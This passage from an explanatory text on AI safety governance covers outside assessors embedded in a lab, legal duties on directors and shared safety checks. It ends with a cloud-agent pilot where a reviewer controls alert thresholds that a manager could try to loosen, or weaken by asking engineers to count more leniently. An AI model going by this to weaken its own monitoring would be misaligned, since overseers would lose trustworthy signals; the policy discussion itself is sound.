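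One remedy is to bring in people who gain nothing from the release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Another remedy is a legal duty. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points to OpenAI's agreement with two state attorneys general that its directors will consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. Companies could also adopt the same rules, so that none falls behind the others by stopping. OpenAI has proposed this, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not settle the exact threshold or how a company would pass the check.

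The developer of the cloud agent can do something similar on a small scale by giving the outside reviewer a copy of the triggers before the pilot and requiring the reviewer's consent to change them. The reviewer can then refuse to let the manager raise a trigger from 5 alerts in 100 to 10 the week before a big contract, but can't stop the manager from asking the engineers to count more leniently.
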